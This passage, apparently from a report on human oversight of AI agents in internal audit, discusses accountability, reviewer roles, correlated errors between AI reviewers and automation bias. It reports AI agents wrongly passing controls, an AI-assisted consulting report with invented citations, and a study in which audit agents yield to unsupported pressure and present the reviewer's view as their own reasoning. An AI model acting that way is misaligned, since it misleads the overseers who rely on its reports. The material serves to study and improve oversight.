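She also needs time, which is missing from the argument. At one minute each, checking all 20,000 of the agent's attribute results for the year would take about 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. Uniqus Consultech's longer list of what a reviewer needs includes competence, capacity, authority and direct access to the evidence. The firm also warns in its paper that "the agent has effectively made the judgment" if a person's approval is only a quick check.

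So the third premise is true of a supervisor who has a week to read ten workpapers but barely true of one who has two days to read 200, even though both sign off in the same way.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias made a more general objection in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that we normally hold a machine's operator or manufacturer responsible for what it does because they know how it behaves and can control it. But neither can predict, even in principle, what a machine that learns from experience will do. Since responsibility requires knowledge and control, nobody can fairly be held responsible for such a machine's actions. In his view, society must either give up these machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

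Some of this applies to audit agents. The auditor who gave the payables agent its goal could not have predicted that it would search the email archive and treat a casual message as an approval. The agent may also change once it is in use. Uniqus Consultech notes that reviewers' corrections may alter the agent's memory or examples even if the underlying model doesn't learn.

But a signer doesn't have to predict what an agent will do, because she can compare its result with the ticket before anyone relies on it. A passenger in a self-driving car that brakes too late has no such chance. In control testing, the gap Matthias describes arises mainly when the signer can't check the results in practice, either because there are too many or because the team didn't keep the evidence. An audit function can change both, so the objection is weaker here than in the cases he had in mind.

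One reply to Matthias is that a person can accept responsibility in advance. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that someone of high enough standing could agree to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even without any other causal link to its actions. They called this a "blank check".

A chief audit executive has already accepted something like that. She knew when she took the job that she would answer for hundreds of tests she would never see, some of them done badly by people she had never met. She is also paid for that responsibility, can refuse to use a tool, and reports to the board, so the reply suits her quite well. It suits a tester much less well if he is two years out of university and his department adopted the agent without asking him. The reply also settles only who must answer for a conclusion,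 not who deserves blame. If an agent fails in a way that no reasonable person could have foreseen or caught, the chief audit executive must still correct the report, but blaming her would be unfair.

### The moral crumple zone

Matthias feared that nobody would be responsible, whereas the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish feared that blame would fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame despite having had only limited control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

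One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let coolant escape, but a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close. Much of the blame fell on operators whom the panel had misled.

An audit file can mislead a supervisor in much the same way. She may read "Attribute 3: pass" as a fact about the approval, when it shows only that the agent reached that result. If the pass is false, the file will still contain her name, the date and the word "reviewed", and an investigator may look no further.

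Elish studied accidents in aviation, nuclear power and driving. Her cases show that misplaced blame happens and how it comes about, but not how often it would happen in audit. An auditor usually has days to question a result, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had a couple of hours during an emergency. The comparison is therefore less apt for a supervisor with a reasonable workload, though it becomes more apt as the workload grows.

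The natural remedy is to hold whoever set the workload and chose the tool accountable. In internal audit, this is mostly the chief audit executive. The IIA's Standard 10.2 already requires her to tell the board and senior management if she has too few suitable people for the audit plan, and Standard 10.3 requires her to train auditors to use their technology and to report how its limitations affect the function's work. If she tells the board that one supervisor can't properly review 200 agent-tested controls, and the board refuses to fund a second, the board is accountable for that decision.

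It makes more sense to divide accountability according to what each person controls than to move all of it up to the chief audit executive, because a supervisor who answers for nothing has little reason to open the evidence. The chief audit executive answers for the conclusion and for the conditions under which people reviewed it. The supervisor answers for whether she did the review she signed for. Even an overworked supervisor controls that, since she can refuse to sign, or she can record what she did not check.

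### A supervisor approves 175 results in one afternoon

In a hypothetical case, a supervisor receives 175 completed control tests from the agent, each about as large as the payables test, and approves them all within four hours.

That gives her 82 seconds for each control and less than a second for each attribute result. She can't have confirmed that the workpapers support their conclusions, as Standard 12.3 requires. The failure is mainly hers if she had two weeks and left the review until the last afternoon, but mainly the chief audit executive's if she was given the files at noon and told to return them by the evening.

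In both versions, the supervisor is accountable for falsely stating that she reviewed 175 tests. Standard 1.1 forbids internal auditors to make misleading statements. She could have written that she read the 20 tests with exceptions and 10 of the passes, and did not review the other 145. That would have been honest and would have told the chief audit executive what remained to be done, though it might have annoyed the executive. Standard 1.1 requires a chief audit executive to maintain an environment in which auditors feel supported when they report legitimate results, but a supervisor may reasonably doubt that her own chief audit executive does this.

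A supervisor's review notes would help to show what she did. Uniqus Consultech asks whether a reviewer could produce evidence of her challenge, not just her approval. According to the IIA's guidance, audit teams usually remove a supervisor's notes from the file once someone has dealt with her questions, though they may keep them separately. A team that uses agents has good reason to keep the notes, because without them the file looks nearly the same whether the supervisor questioned 30 results or none.

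### The vendor changes the model in July

The agent tests 90 controls in the first half of the year. In July, the vendor replaces the underlying model without telling anyone, and the agent then tests the other 110. The old model reported an exception when the only approval was an informal email, but the new one passes the control. In November, a tester notices that two nearly identical controls have different results.

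The vendor caused the inconsistency, and it may be liable to the company if its contract promised notice of such changes. The chief audit executive is still accountable for all 200 conclusions and has to work out which depend on the model's treatment of emails. If she never asked the vendor for notice, she also has to explain why.

The tester can at least be held accountable for recording which version of the agent produced each result. This may require the vendor's help because, as Uniqus Consultech points out, a model's behaviour can change while the customer's connection to it looks the same. The paper recommends fixing the version where the vendor allows it, and otherwise running the same known cases at intervals and investigating if the answers change.

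If the old model is no longer available, nobody can rerun the first 90 tests as they originally ran. The work may still meet Standard 14.6, under which a competent person should be able to repeat it and get the same results. That person doesn't need the old model, but does need the tickets, emails, access logs and the rule for what counts as an approval. If the team kept only the agent's summaries, nobody can repeat the work, and the chief audit executive can't defend the conclusions.

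Suppose the recheck shows that four of the controls tested after the change passed when they shouldn't have, and that a September report to the committee relied on those passes. If the error is significant by the criteria agreed with the board, Standard 11.4 requires the chief audit executive to send the correction promptly to everyone who received the original. Under the guidance, she should also find the cause and act to prevent a repeat. Telling the committee that the vendor changed the model would not be enough.

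### Nobody opened the evidence

In another invented company, the agent writes its results straight into the audit file, and a workflow marks each control as reviewed when the supervisor closes the engagement. One control passed in March, and the final report lists it as effective even though nobody opened its workpaper or any of its evidence.

The audit function adopted the pass by relying on it in the report, so the chief audit executive is accountable for it and the accountability gap Matthias feared does not arise. But the report implies that an auditor used professional judgement to consider whether the evidence supported the pass, and no auditor did.

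The IIA's standards require internal auditors, the supervisor and the chief audit executive to review the engagement's documentation, but they don't require a person to open every ticket. A team could reasonably argue that it can leave one ticket unopened and still comply, but this would be much harder to argue for an entire control. If the team didn't meet the standard, Standard 15.1 requires the report to disclose this, with the reason and the effect on the conclusions. An accurate sentence might be "an automated test found no exceptions, and no auditor reviewed it".

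The agent may well have been right to pass the control. But if a committee member asks why the control was judged effective, the chief audit executive can only give the agent's explanation, and she has no view of her own on whether that explanation is right.

### Reports that firms issued without adequate checking

The clearest documented failure is a consulting report that Deloitte's Australian firm wrote for the Australian government. In October 2025, the Associated Press reported that the firm would repay part of its fee of about A$440,000. The report reviewed a computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. It cited academic work that doesn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. A revised version disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI system. The government department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

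Deloitte, not the supplier of the AI model, answered for the report by correcting it and returning money. The duties above would assign accountability the same way, although this was neither an audit nor a test of controls. The errors came to light because an academic read the published report and noticed references to work that he didn't believe existed. An outside reader couldn't catch a false pass on the payables control this way, because nobody outside the company can look up its access tickets.

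The allegations against Delve, a US start-up that automates compliance work, are closer to control testing, but they are unproven. They concern SOC 2 reports, in which an outside auditor evaluates a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. In March 2026, an anonymous writer using the name DeepDelver accused Delve of giving customers fabricated evidence, including minutes of board meetings and results of tests that never took place. *Scandalo Delve* (Blasting News, 2026) also recounts claims that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before any independent review and that auditors approved them without checking. A leaked spreadsheet of draft reports allegedly showed that 99.8 percent of the SOC 2 reports had identical text, including the same grammatical errors.

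Delve denies this. It says it is an automation platform that provides templates, not pre-filled evidence, and that independent licensed auditors issue the reports and opinions. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the accusations falsified and generated by AI, according to Blasting News' *Delve nella bufera* (2026). Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, described the matter as still unfolding and said nobody can tell how widespread such practices are.

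Much of Delve's reply is about who is accountable. If independent auditors did examine the evidence and reach their own opinions, the reply is good, and the templates were a convenience. If the allegations were true, the auditors would still be accountable for the reports they signed, but the conclusions would have come from Delve, which disclaimed them. The case may also have little to do with AI. One of DeepDelver's complaints is that Delve used less AI than customers believed, and a template can produce an unchecked conclusion as easily as an agent can.

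### Penalties for auditors and supervisors

No regulator appears to have published a case against someone for signing an AI agent's conclusion about a control. The existing cases concern work done by people.

The best-known case against internal auditors followed the sales scandal at the US bank Wells Fargo. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, named David Julian, the bank's former chief auditor, and Paul McLinko, a former executive audit director, in its *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025). In January, the OCC (2025) announced penalties of $7 million for Julian and $1.5 million for McLinko. Both men appealed. In April, the OCC (2025) settled with Julian for $100,000 and with McLinko for $50,000. Both also received personal cease and desist orders.

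The case shows that a regulator may pursue the head of an internal audit function personally, but not that signing unread work leads to a penalty. GRIP's *OCC settles with ex-Wells Fargo internal auditors for $150,000* says the two men were charged with failing to detect, document and escalate the bank's improper sales practices. The settlement ended the appeal, so it is unknown how much of the January decision would have survived.

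A case from external audit is much closer to approving work without reading it. In May 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged the audit firm BF Borgers and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, over work used in more than 1,500 company filings. According to the SEC, staff copied workpapers from earlier audits and changed the dates. The papers recorded planning meetings that never took place and falsely stated that Borgers and a second reviewer had reviewed and approved the work. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, and the SEC permanently suspended both from practising before it as accountants.

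This was deliberate fraud on a large scale, and a supervisor rushing through 175 approvals is not comparable. But the SEC only had to show that the files recorded reviews that hadn't happened, not that each company's accounts were wrong. A supervisor's approval of an agent's work also records that a review took place, and that record can be false even if all 175 of the agent's results are right.

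## Who should review the agent's work

One person rarely has all the access, knowledge and authority needed to catch an agent's mistakes. The tester who ran the payables agent knows what he asked it to do, but only the supervisor can send the workpaper back. The person who maintains the agent may be the only one who knows it misread emails in last month's audits too.

### Five roles and what each one needs

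Two of the roles in this table come from the IIA's standards. Standard 12.3 covers supervision, and IFACI's *Appendix How to implement the GIAS in the european public sector* (2025) lists internal quality assessment as Standard 12.1. The other three roles split work that a single tester used to do.

| Role | Job | Must be able to see | Must be able to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Gives the agent its task and answers its questions | The control's description, the agent's steps and any records it could not open | To start or continue a run |
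| First reviewer | Compares the agent's results with the evidence | The original tickets, emails and logs, and the agent's instructions | Any pass that the evidence does not support |
| Supervisor | Decides whether the work supports the conclusion | What the first reviewer opened, changed and left unchecked | The conclusion, or a deadline that leaves no time for review |
| Tool owner | Maintains the agent's instructions, version and permissions | Results that reviewers overturned in any audit, and the vendor's changes | A new version, or a use that nobody has tested |
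| Quality assessor | Examines afterwards whether the reviews worked | Finished files, including passes that nobody questioned | A claim of review that the file does not support |

The first reviewer may not be able to see the evidence. The company may have let the payables agent search the email archive without giving her access, so she gets an error message when she clicks the link behind the three doubtful passes. She could ask the agent what the email said, but then she would be relying on it to check its own work. Someone has to give her access or send her the original message with the rest of its thread.

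The first reviewer's authority to reject the agent's work has to fit the kind of mistake she is looking for. She needs to be able to reject a pass because the evidence is too weak, such as a single vague email. If she must first prove that nobody approved the access, most false passes will go uncorrected.

Even small teams have reason to include the tool owner. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) interviewed four practitioners about agents that help people look for failures in AI products. The practitioners regarded the agents themselves as systems that somebody has to maintain and evaluate. An audit team that uses one agent on 200 controls has at least as much reason to maintain and evaluate it, since a single bad instruction could affect all 200.

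### Review and oversight

The FRC distinguishes reviewing an agent's final output from overseeing the agent while it works. The overseer might read an intermediate output, authorise an action or choose the next step. She does this at control points, where the agent stops because it has met a criterion, such as finishing an intermediate output, being about to take a particular kind of action, or having run for a set time.

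In the payables test, one control point could come after the agent pulls the list of 400 grants, so that someone can compare the count with the access system. Another could come when an approval field is blank and the agent is about to accept an email instead. The operator would then have only one email to check and could ask the manager what it meant, whereas a supervisor reviewing the work a week later would have 100 passes to check. The FRC warns that if nobody catches an error early, the team may have to repeat the whole workflow.

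Oversight can also introduce errors. The FRC notes that the output may be deficient if the person at a control point doesn't understand the task, lacks technical knowledge or shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An operator who approves each step may miss a problem in how the steps combine. For example, he could sensibly approve the attributes, the list and the email search, but not notice that the conclusion in the final workpaper goes beyond what the test covered. A team therefore needs both oversight and review, and the person who authorised the steps shouldn't be the only one to review the result.

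The FRC's description of a competent reviewer was written for external audit but also suits internal audit well. The reviewer must be able to identify likely deficiencies in the output. Audit expertise may be enough for some tools, while others need a specialist. She should check that the output is complete, accurate, consistent and appropriate for its intended use, and that it fits what she knows about the organisation. She should also know how the tool tends to fail.

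The FRC suggests that a reviewer may form an independent view of some or all of the output and compare that view with what the agent produced. For the payables control, she could open five of the 25 tickets and decide whether each passes before she looks at the agent's answers. This takes longer than reading the agent's explanation and asking whether it sounds right, but it can catch a summary that is plausible but distorted.

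How much review a tool needs depends partly on who writes its prompts. The FRC says lighter review may be appropriate if a tool performs consistently well in testing and staff know how to use it. If users write their own prompts, central testing gives less confidence, and more extensive review may be appropriate. A team whose testers write their own prompts for the agent should therefore plan for more review than a team that uses a fixed set of tested prompts.

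### What Riveron and Snowflake say they do

Two organisations have described their arrangements in some detail. Both descriptions are their own accounts, and both organisations have something to sell.

Riveron uses different agents for different steps of an audit. It promises that its professionals review every test result, but doesn't define a "result". In the invented example, "every test result" could mean 200 conclusions about controls or 20,000 attribute results, and reviewing all 20,000 would take far more work.

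Snowflake's internal audit team uses the data platform that the company sells, and describes its division of work as "AI prepares, auditors conclude". Software processes data and does the first analysis, and auditors make every final evaluation. For Sarbanes-Oxley work, the team submits its templates and evidence to Petual.ai, a tool that drafts the documentation for auditors to review. Snowflake says this now takes hours instead of weeks, and that AI has saved its auditors more than 3,500 hours in 2026.

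Snowflake promises that auditors will check AI output before anyone relies on it. Its two examples are drafted documentation and exceptions that the AI surfaces, so neither covers an exception that the AI missed. The team's dashboards scan all access permissions for violations, and the team no longer pulls samples for periodic reviews. In its account, Snowflake does not explain how an auditor would find a violation that a dashboard failed to flag.

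Neither organisation reports how often its reviewers overturn a result or how long they spend on each one. Both arrangements could work well, but a written division of labour may not be followed in practice. Park and colleagues gave 71 people AI agents to help them find failures in a shopping assistant, and left them the final decision on what counted as a failure. The participants often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with little change. Most of them probably had less training in scepticism than internal auditors do, and they were not testing controls.

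### Reviewing one's own instructions and tools

*Standards Update Mapping new to old*, a comparison of the IIA's earlier and current standards, quotes the earlier definitions of independence as freedom from conditions that threaten internal audit's ability to do its work without bias, and of objectivity as an unbiased state of mind. A tester who writes the agent's instructions and then reviews its results is still independent of the payables department. The problem is closer to one of objectivity, because even if he isn't biased in the ordinary sense, he may repeat in his review a mistake he made in the instructions.

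Suppose the tester wrote "check that a manager approved the request" and forgot to add "before access began". The agent passes a grant that the manager approved two days after access began. When the tester reads "approval: pass", he assumes the approval came first, because that is what he meant to ask for.

Grant Thornton's *The unexpected obstacle to AI enabled SOX and internal audit* describes the opposite mistake. Imprecisely written test procedures may cause a test to flag transactions as missing approvals that were in the evidence all along. The business unit then objects, and the person who wrote the procedures learns about the problem. If the procedures produce mistaken passes instead, that person could use them for years.

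The auditor who wrote the agent's instructions has one advantage as a reviewer, since he can quickly tell when the agent has departed from them. It makes sense for him to do an early check. Someone else should then start from the control's description and write down the attributes she would test before reading his instructions. In a team of two, this can be the other auditor. An auditor who works alone could swap files with a colleague at another organisation, if confidentiality allows.

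A similar problem arises when internal audit builds the tool. Snowflake's auditors use an AI coding agent to build the scripts, dashboards and apps they use to test controls. Auditors can test payables with a tool they built, just as they can with a spreadsheet they made, as long as somebody checks that it works. But if the board asks whether the tool itself is reliable, the people who built it are poorly placed to answer. A separate quality assessor or an outside firm could answer more credibly.

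Internal audit's independence is at greater risk if managers start to depend on the tool. Snowflake describes an app that reconciles payroll reports and saves the people who run the controls over 500 hours a year, but doesn't say whether they use it to perform the controls or only to give the auditors evidence. If internal audit built the app and managers perform their controls with it, the auditors would be testing their own work the next time they audited payroll.

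### Whether reviewers will keep the skill to review

Auditors have traditionally learned to recognize a bad approval by reading many good ones. A junior auditor who has read several hundred access tickets knows that payables managers usually mention why the employee needs the access, so an approval that says only "go ahead" looks odd to her. If agents read the tickets instead, future supervisors may never learn to notice such things.

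The FRC mentions the erosion of human expertise as a risk to audit firms, but sets it aside because its guidance covers only risks to the quality of individual audits. The IIA's *Internal Audit Upskilling for Critical AI Capabilities*, a July 2026 article that is not formal guidance, comes closer to addressing this risk. Gina Adelphia, who heads internal audit at the property company Jones Lang LaSalle, says auditors who took pride in crafting workpapers will have to hand that task to the technology. Stefan Lundborg, a former head of internal audit at Örebro University, says auditors will need to know enough about the models and the data to spot errors in output that looks reasonable.

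Both may be right about someone who has already tested controls for ten years, but a graduate who starts next year still has to acquire that knowledge. It won't necessarily be lost, since auditors stopped adding up columns by hand long ago and can still find errors in a spreadsheet. Reviewing agents' work may also teach new skills. Neither the FRC nor the IIA article gives data on how quickly review skill fades or how much practice would preserve it.

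A cautious team could have each junior auditor test a few controls by hand every quarter, without seeing the agent's results first. This would take up some of the hours the agent saved, but it would also give the team a second set of results to compare with the agent's.

### A second AI as the reviewer

A team short of competent people could have a second agent review the first one's work. In the IIA article, John Romano of the accounting firm Baker Tilly says he has seen some internal audit functions begin to use agents to review workpapers. An agent could read all 20,000 of the year's attribute results, which no supervisor has time to do.

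The FRC supports using AI models to review an agent's output as one safeguard among several. Different models may have different capabilities and biases, so one may notice what another missed. The FRC says a model can also usefully review its own output if the second prompt gives it different priorities. After the review, the system could revise the output, reject it or pass it to a person.

This helps more when the two models make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority's label as correct.

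The best single model was right on 71.8 percent of the pairs, and a majority vote of all nine was right on 72.0 percent. A vote of nine models with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have been right on about 94 percent. The vote did worse than the best single model on two other sets of sentences and on a task of picking the better of two answers.

The vote helped so little because the models tended to fail on the same pairs. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such case. All nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 9.1 percent of those answers were wrong.

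Kohli measured this overlap as a correlation, which is 0 if one model's errors reveal nothing about another's and 1 if the models always fail together. The average across pairs of models was 0.391. A standard formula from survey research converts this into a number of independent votes, where *n* is the number of models and *r* is their average correlation:

independent votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

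Adding more models can't raise the total above 1/*r*, or about 2.6 independent votes, unless the new models make less similar errors. Buying from different vendors may not help, because models from the same developer had only slightly more similar errors than models from different ones. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation between their errors to 0.456.

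The invented agent passed 12 of the 30 controls that it should have stopped, a miss rate of 40 percent. Suppose a second agent with the same miss rate reviews its work. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies a standard result about correlated failures to this kind of case. If each agent misses a share *p* of the faults, the share that both miss is *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *r* is the correlation between their misses.

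| Correlation between the agents' misses | Both miss, if each misses 40% | Both miss, if each misses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 16% | 1% |
| 0.391 (Kohli's average) | 25% | 4.5% |
| 1 (identical) | 40% | 10% |

The second agent would catch about seven of the 12 false passes if its errors were independent of the first agent's, but only about four at Kohli's correlation. With better agents, correlation increases the remaining misses by a larger proportion. If each agent misses only 10 percent, an independent second review cuts the misses by 90 percent, while a correlated one cuts them by only a little more than half.

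These figures use a correlation measured on a task quite unlike audit. Kohli's models are fairly old, and Kohli deliberately included sentence pairs on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. Even so, on the 179 pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

A more important limitation is that all nine models answered the same question from the same prompt. The FRC proposes that one model examine another's work with different priorities. An agent told to find reasons to reject each approval might make quite different mistakes from the agent that looked for approvals. Kohli's results don't rule this out, and an audit team could test it on controls with known faults.

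Ghanem and Al-Bander reach a much more pessimistic figure for an internal audit team that checks an agent's work with a second agent from the same model family. In their model, the team finds and reports 5.9 percent of the faults it could in principle see. However, they assumed, rather than measured, that 90 percent of the second agent's misses share a cause with the first agent's and that the team reports 60 percent of what it finds. If the shared portion is 46 percent, which they derive from Kohli's panel, the second agent catches about 51 percent of the faults the first agent missed, compared with about 10 percent under the original assumption.

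They recommend using fixed rules for the checks on which a conclusion depends. A script that compares two dates doesn't use a language model, so it avoids the errors that could come from sharing one with the agent. But if it reads the dates through the same connector as the agent, and the connector has turned 3 April into 4 March, the script will repeat the error. A person who opens the original ticket relies on neither the model nor the connector, though she may still struggle with the same ambiguous email.

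Running a second agent can still be worthwhile, since catching four false passes is better than catching none. But it would be a mistake to count two agents' agreement as two separate opinions and reduce human review because of it.

### When a reviewer disagrees with the agent

A human reviewer can also lose her independence from the agent if it changes its answer to match her opinion. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) tested how readily this happens.

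Each agent played a senior associate at an external audit firm auditing a fictional manufacturer. It had to estimate one of three balances, such as the allowance for customers who won't pay. In every case, management had recorded a lower figure than the audit team expected. In one, it recorded $850,000 when the team expected $1.9 to $2.0 million. Half of the time, the agent saw only management's explanation, and the rest of the time it also saw three supporting documents.

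After the agent gave its estimate, it received a message from someone who said the figure was too high or too low but gave no reason or new evidence. The sender was the engagement partner, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another firm or the client's chief financial officer. For comparison, Wang also tested a neutral request to confirm or revise the estimate. Wang ran this on 12 model settings (eight models, some at more than one level of reasoning) and analysed 9,050 responses to the follow-up messages.

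Compared with the neutral message, the partner's bare disagreement significantly shifted the average estimate in nine of the 12 settings. The colleague's and the outside reviewer's each did so in seven. Under a stricter test that corrects for the number of comparisons, the counts fall to eight for the partner, three for the colleague and six for the outside reviewer.

When the finance chief pushed for management's lower figure, GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never lowered their estimates. Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in about a third of trials and the Qwen model in about a quarter. Because the agents deferred to an outside reviewer about as readily as to a colleague, Wang concludes that they distinguish people with a stake in the outcome from people without one.

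The models also differed in which direction they moved the estimate. GPT-6 and Opus almost always moved it only upward, which was the more cautious direction. Sonnet, Haiku, Gemma and Qwen (with reasoning switched on) moved it both ways. Sonnet lowered the estimate by an average of 20 percent of the gap between management's figure and the team's when the partner called it too high, and raised it by 30 percent of the gap when the partner called it too low. Neither model size nor the amount of reasoning predicted which pattern a model followed.

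In some messages, the partner hinted at a promotion or the finance chief hinted at a job. The agents changed their estimates less after these hints than after an irrelevant remark of similar length, and they were much more likely to refer the matter to someone else and to name a threat to independence. Praise in the hints may explain part of the smaller change in estimates, because an earlier version of the irrelevant remark that praised the work had a similar effect in several models.

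The most troubling result for an audit team is that when agents changed their estimates, only a minority of their explanations mentioned the person who had disagreed. The agents usually worked out the new figure again from the case materials. An agent can therefore present a reviewer's opinion back to her as its own reasoning, which Wang describes as two checks collapsing into one.

Suppose the agent reports one payables grant as an exception because the approval came late. The supervisor, in a hurry, writes that this seems too strict. The agent reconsiders, finds an earlier message that could count as approval, and changes the result to a pass. With a plausible argument and a supervisor's signature, the workpaper now looks as though the two reached the same view separately, when the only new input was her impatience. Wang warns that two agents reviewing each other might converge in the same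 way, though the experiment didn't test that.

Wang accepts that a partner's comment is a legitimate part of a review, but argues that the agent should change its judgement only for a new reason, which the record should show. Wang proposes instructing the agent to treat an unsupported challenge as a request for evidence, but hasn't tested this instruction. Wang also recommends keeping the whole exchange on file and repeating a test of this kind whenever the vendor updates the model.

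The experiment differs from the payables test in several ways. The agents performed analytical review, in which an auditor compares a balance with an expected figure, rather than control testing. They had no tools, so they couldn't look for another document when challenged. An agent that can reopen the ticket might hold its position better, or might find more material to justify giving way. There was no correct estimate, so Wang measured how far the agents changed their estimates, not whether they became less accurate. Each challenge was a single message, and all the cases concerned one fictional company.

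It is also unclear how an internal audit agent would respond to the payables manager. Like the finance chief, he has a stake in the outcome, but he is also the agent's colleague. Wang's comparison with the outside reviewer suggests that the stake would matter more, but no one in the experiment was a colleague with a stake in the outcome.

A supervisor can avoid much of the problem by not asking the agent to reconsider. If she thinks the email isn't an approval, she can change the result herself and record her reason under her own name. If she isn't sure, she can ask the manager which request he was answering.

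## Why reviewers defer to automated results

A reviewer who has the evidence, the authority to reject a result and enough time to use both may still approve a false pass. Psychologists have studied this kind of mistake since the 1990s, first in simulated cockpits and later with doctors, teachers and people recruited online. Few of the experiments involve auditors, and apparently none involves a person reviewing an agent's test of a control, so applying their findings to internal audit requires some caution.

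### Four explanations for the same quick approval

People with automation bias check a machine's output too little, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they also discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine did not flag. A supervisor makes an error of commission if she agrees with the agent that "fine by me, go ahead" is an approval when the rest of the thread is about another employee. She makes an error of omission if she doesn't notice that the agent couldn't open three of the 25 tickets, a problem left out of the workpaper.

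In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked people to monitor a simulated flight, some of them with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. They did worse on the monitoring task than people who had no aid.

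Accepting most of a machine's answers isn't a bias if the machine is usually right and checking takes a long time. In the invented example, the agent passed 180 controls, 12 of them wrongly. If a proper check takes half an hour, checking all 180 would take 90 hours, or 7.5 hours per error if the reviewer caught all 12. If the agent had wrongly passed only one control, the reviewer would spend the same 90 hours to find one error, and a team might reasonably spend most of that time on other work. Reasonable reliance therefore depends on the agent's error rate and on the damage a missed error could do, and a supervisor who knows neither can only guess how much to rely on the agent.

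Complacency is a failure to keep watching. A supervisor whose last 50 workpapers were fine may stop opening the evidence, and so never check the agent's answer against it. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey distinguished complacency from bias in a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed both to how people divide their attention.

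People can also trust a machine too little. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes algorithm aversion as resistance to relying on algorithms even when they demonstrably outperform human judgement.

Suppose a supervisor approves the payables control 90 seconds after opening the workpaper. Any of these could be the reason.

| Explanation | What happened | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
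| Reasonable reliance | She knew that colleagues had rechecked many of the agent's results on similar tickets and found almost no errors | Records of those rechecks, covering the same kind of evidence |
| Automation bias | She read the email, thought it vague, and let the agent's pass settle the matter | She rejects the same email when a junior auditor relies on it |
| Complacency | She opened nothing, because nothing had been wrong for months | A log with no opened documents, and no recheck records to justify that |
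| Algorithm aversion | The agent had flagged the email as doubtful, and she dismissed the flag as a machine being fussy | She takes the same flag seriously when a colleague raises it |

The audit file would look much the same in every case. A correct result wouldn't show which case occurred either, because a complacent supervisor is right whenever the agent is. A log of opened documents shows whether she opened the email, but not what she concluded from it.

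A better test gives reviewers identical work under different labels. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a randomised experiment of this kind on grading. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the more than 1,300 teachers who took part were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI system had given it. An audit team could copy the design with little effort by having reviewers check a few old workpapers, half of them labelled as an agent's work and half as a junior auditor's.

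### Why errors get past a reviewer

Most of an agent's results are right, which makes the wrong ones harder to find. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner measured this effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), in which people looked for a target in cluttered images. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did.

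Errors in an audit file can be rarer still. If each of the agent's 12 false passes rests on three wrong attribute results, a supervisor reading all 180 passes would read 18,000 results, of which 36, or one in 500, are wrong. But reading an email is a different task from spotting a knife in a suitcase, and the size of the effect on access tickets is unknown.

The agent also writes well and cites documents. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. The closest evidence comes from experiments on AI explanations. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. In another experiment, by Umerenkov and colleagues,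 written explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

*Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link that opens the manager's email in its full thread meets this condition. A paragraph explaining why the email counts as an approval does not, because the reviewer still has to find the thread.

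Checking a result usually takes more effort than agreeing with it, and this affects how people review. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop*, using a task that resembles attribute testing. They showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written the statements, so they knew which were wrong.

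Half of the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. They let more errors through than the other participants did, but wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent against 66, though the difference disappeared in the researchers' fuller statistical model. Requiring a correction therefore has a drawback for a team worried about false passes, which the team would miss if it measured only overall accuracy.

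The type of error mattered much more than the extra step:

| Error in the AI's figure | Share of participants' answers that caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt number, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Real figure taken from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Figure that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

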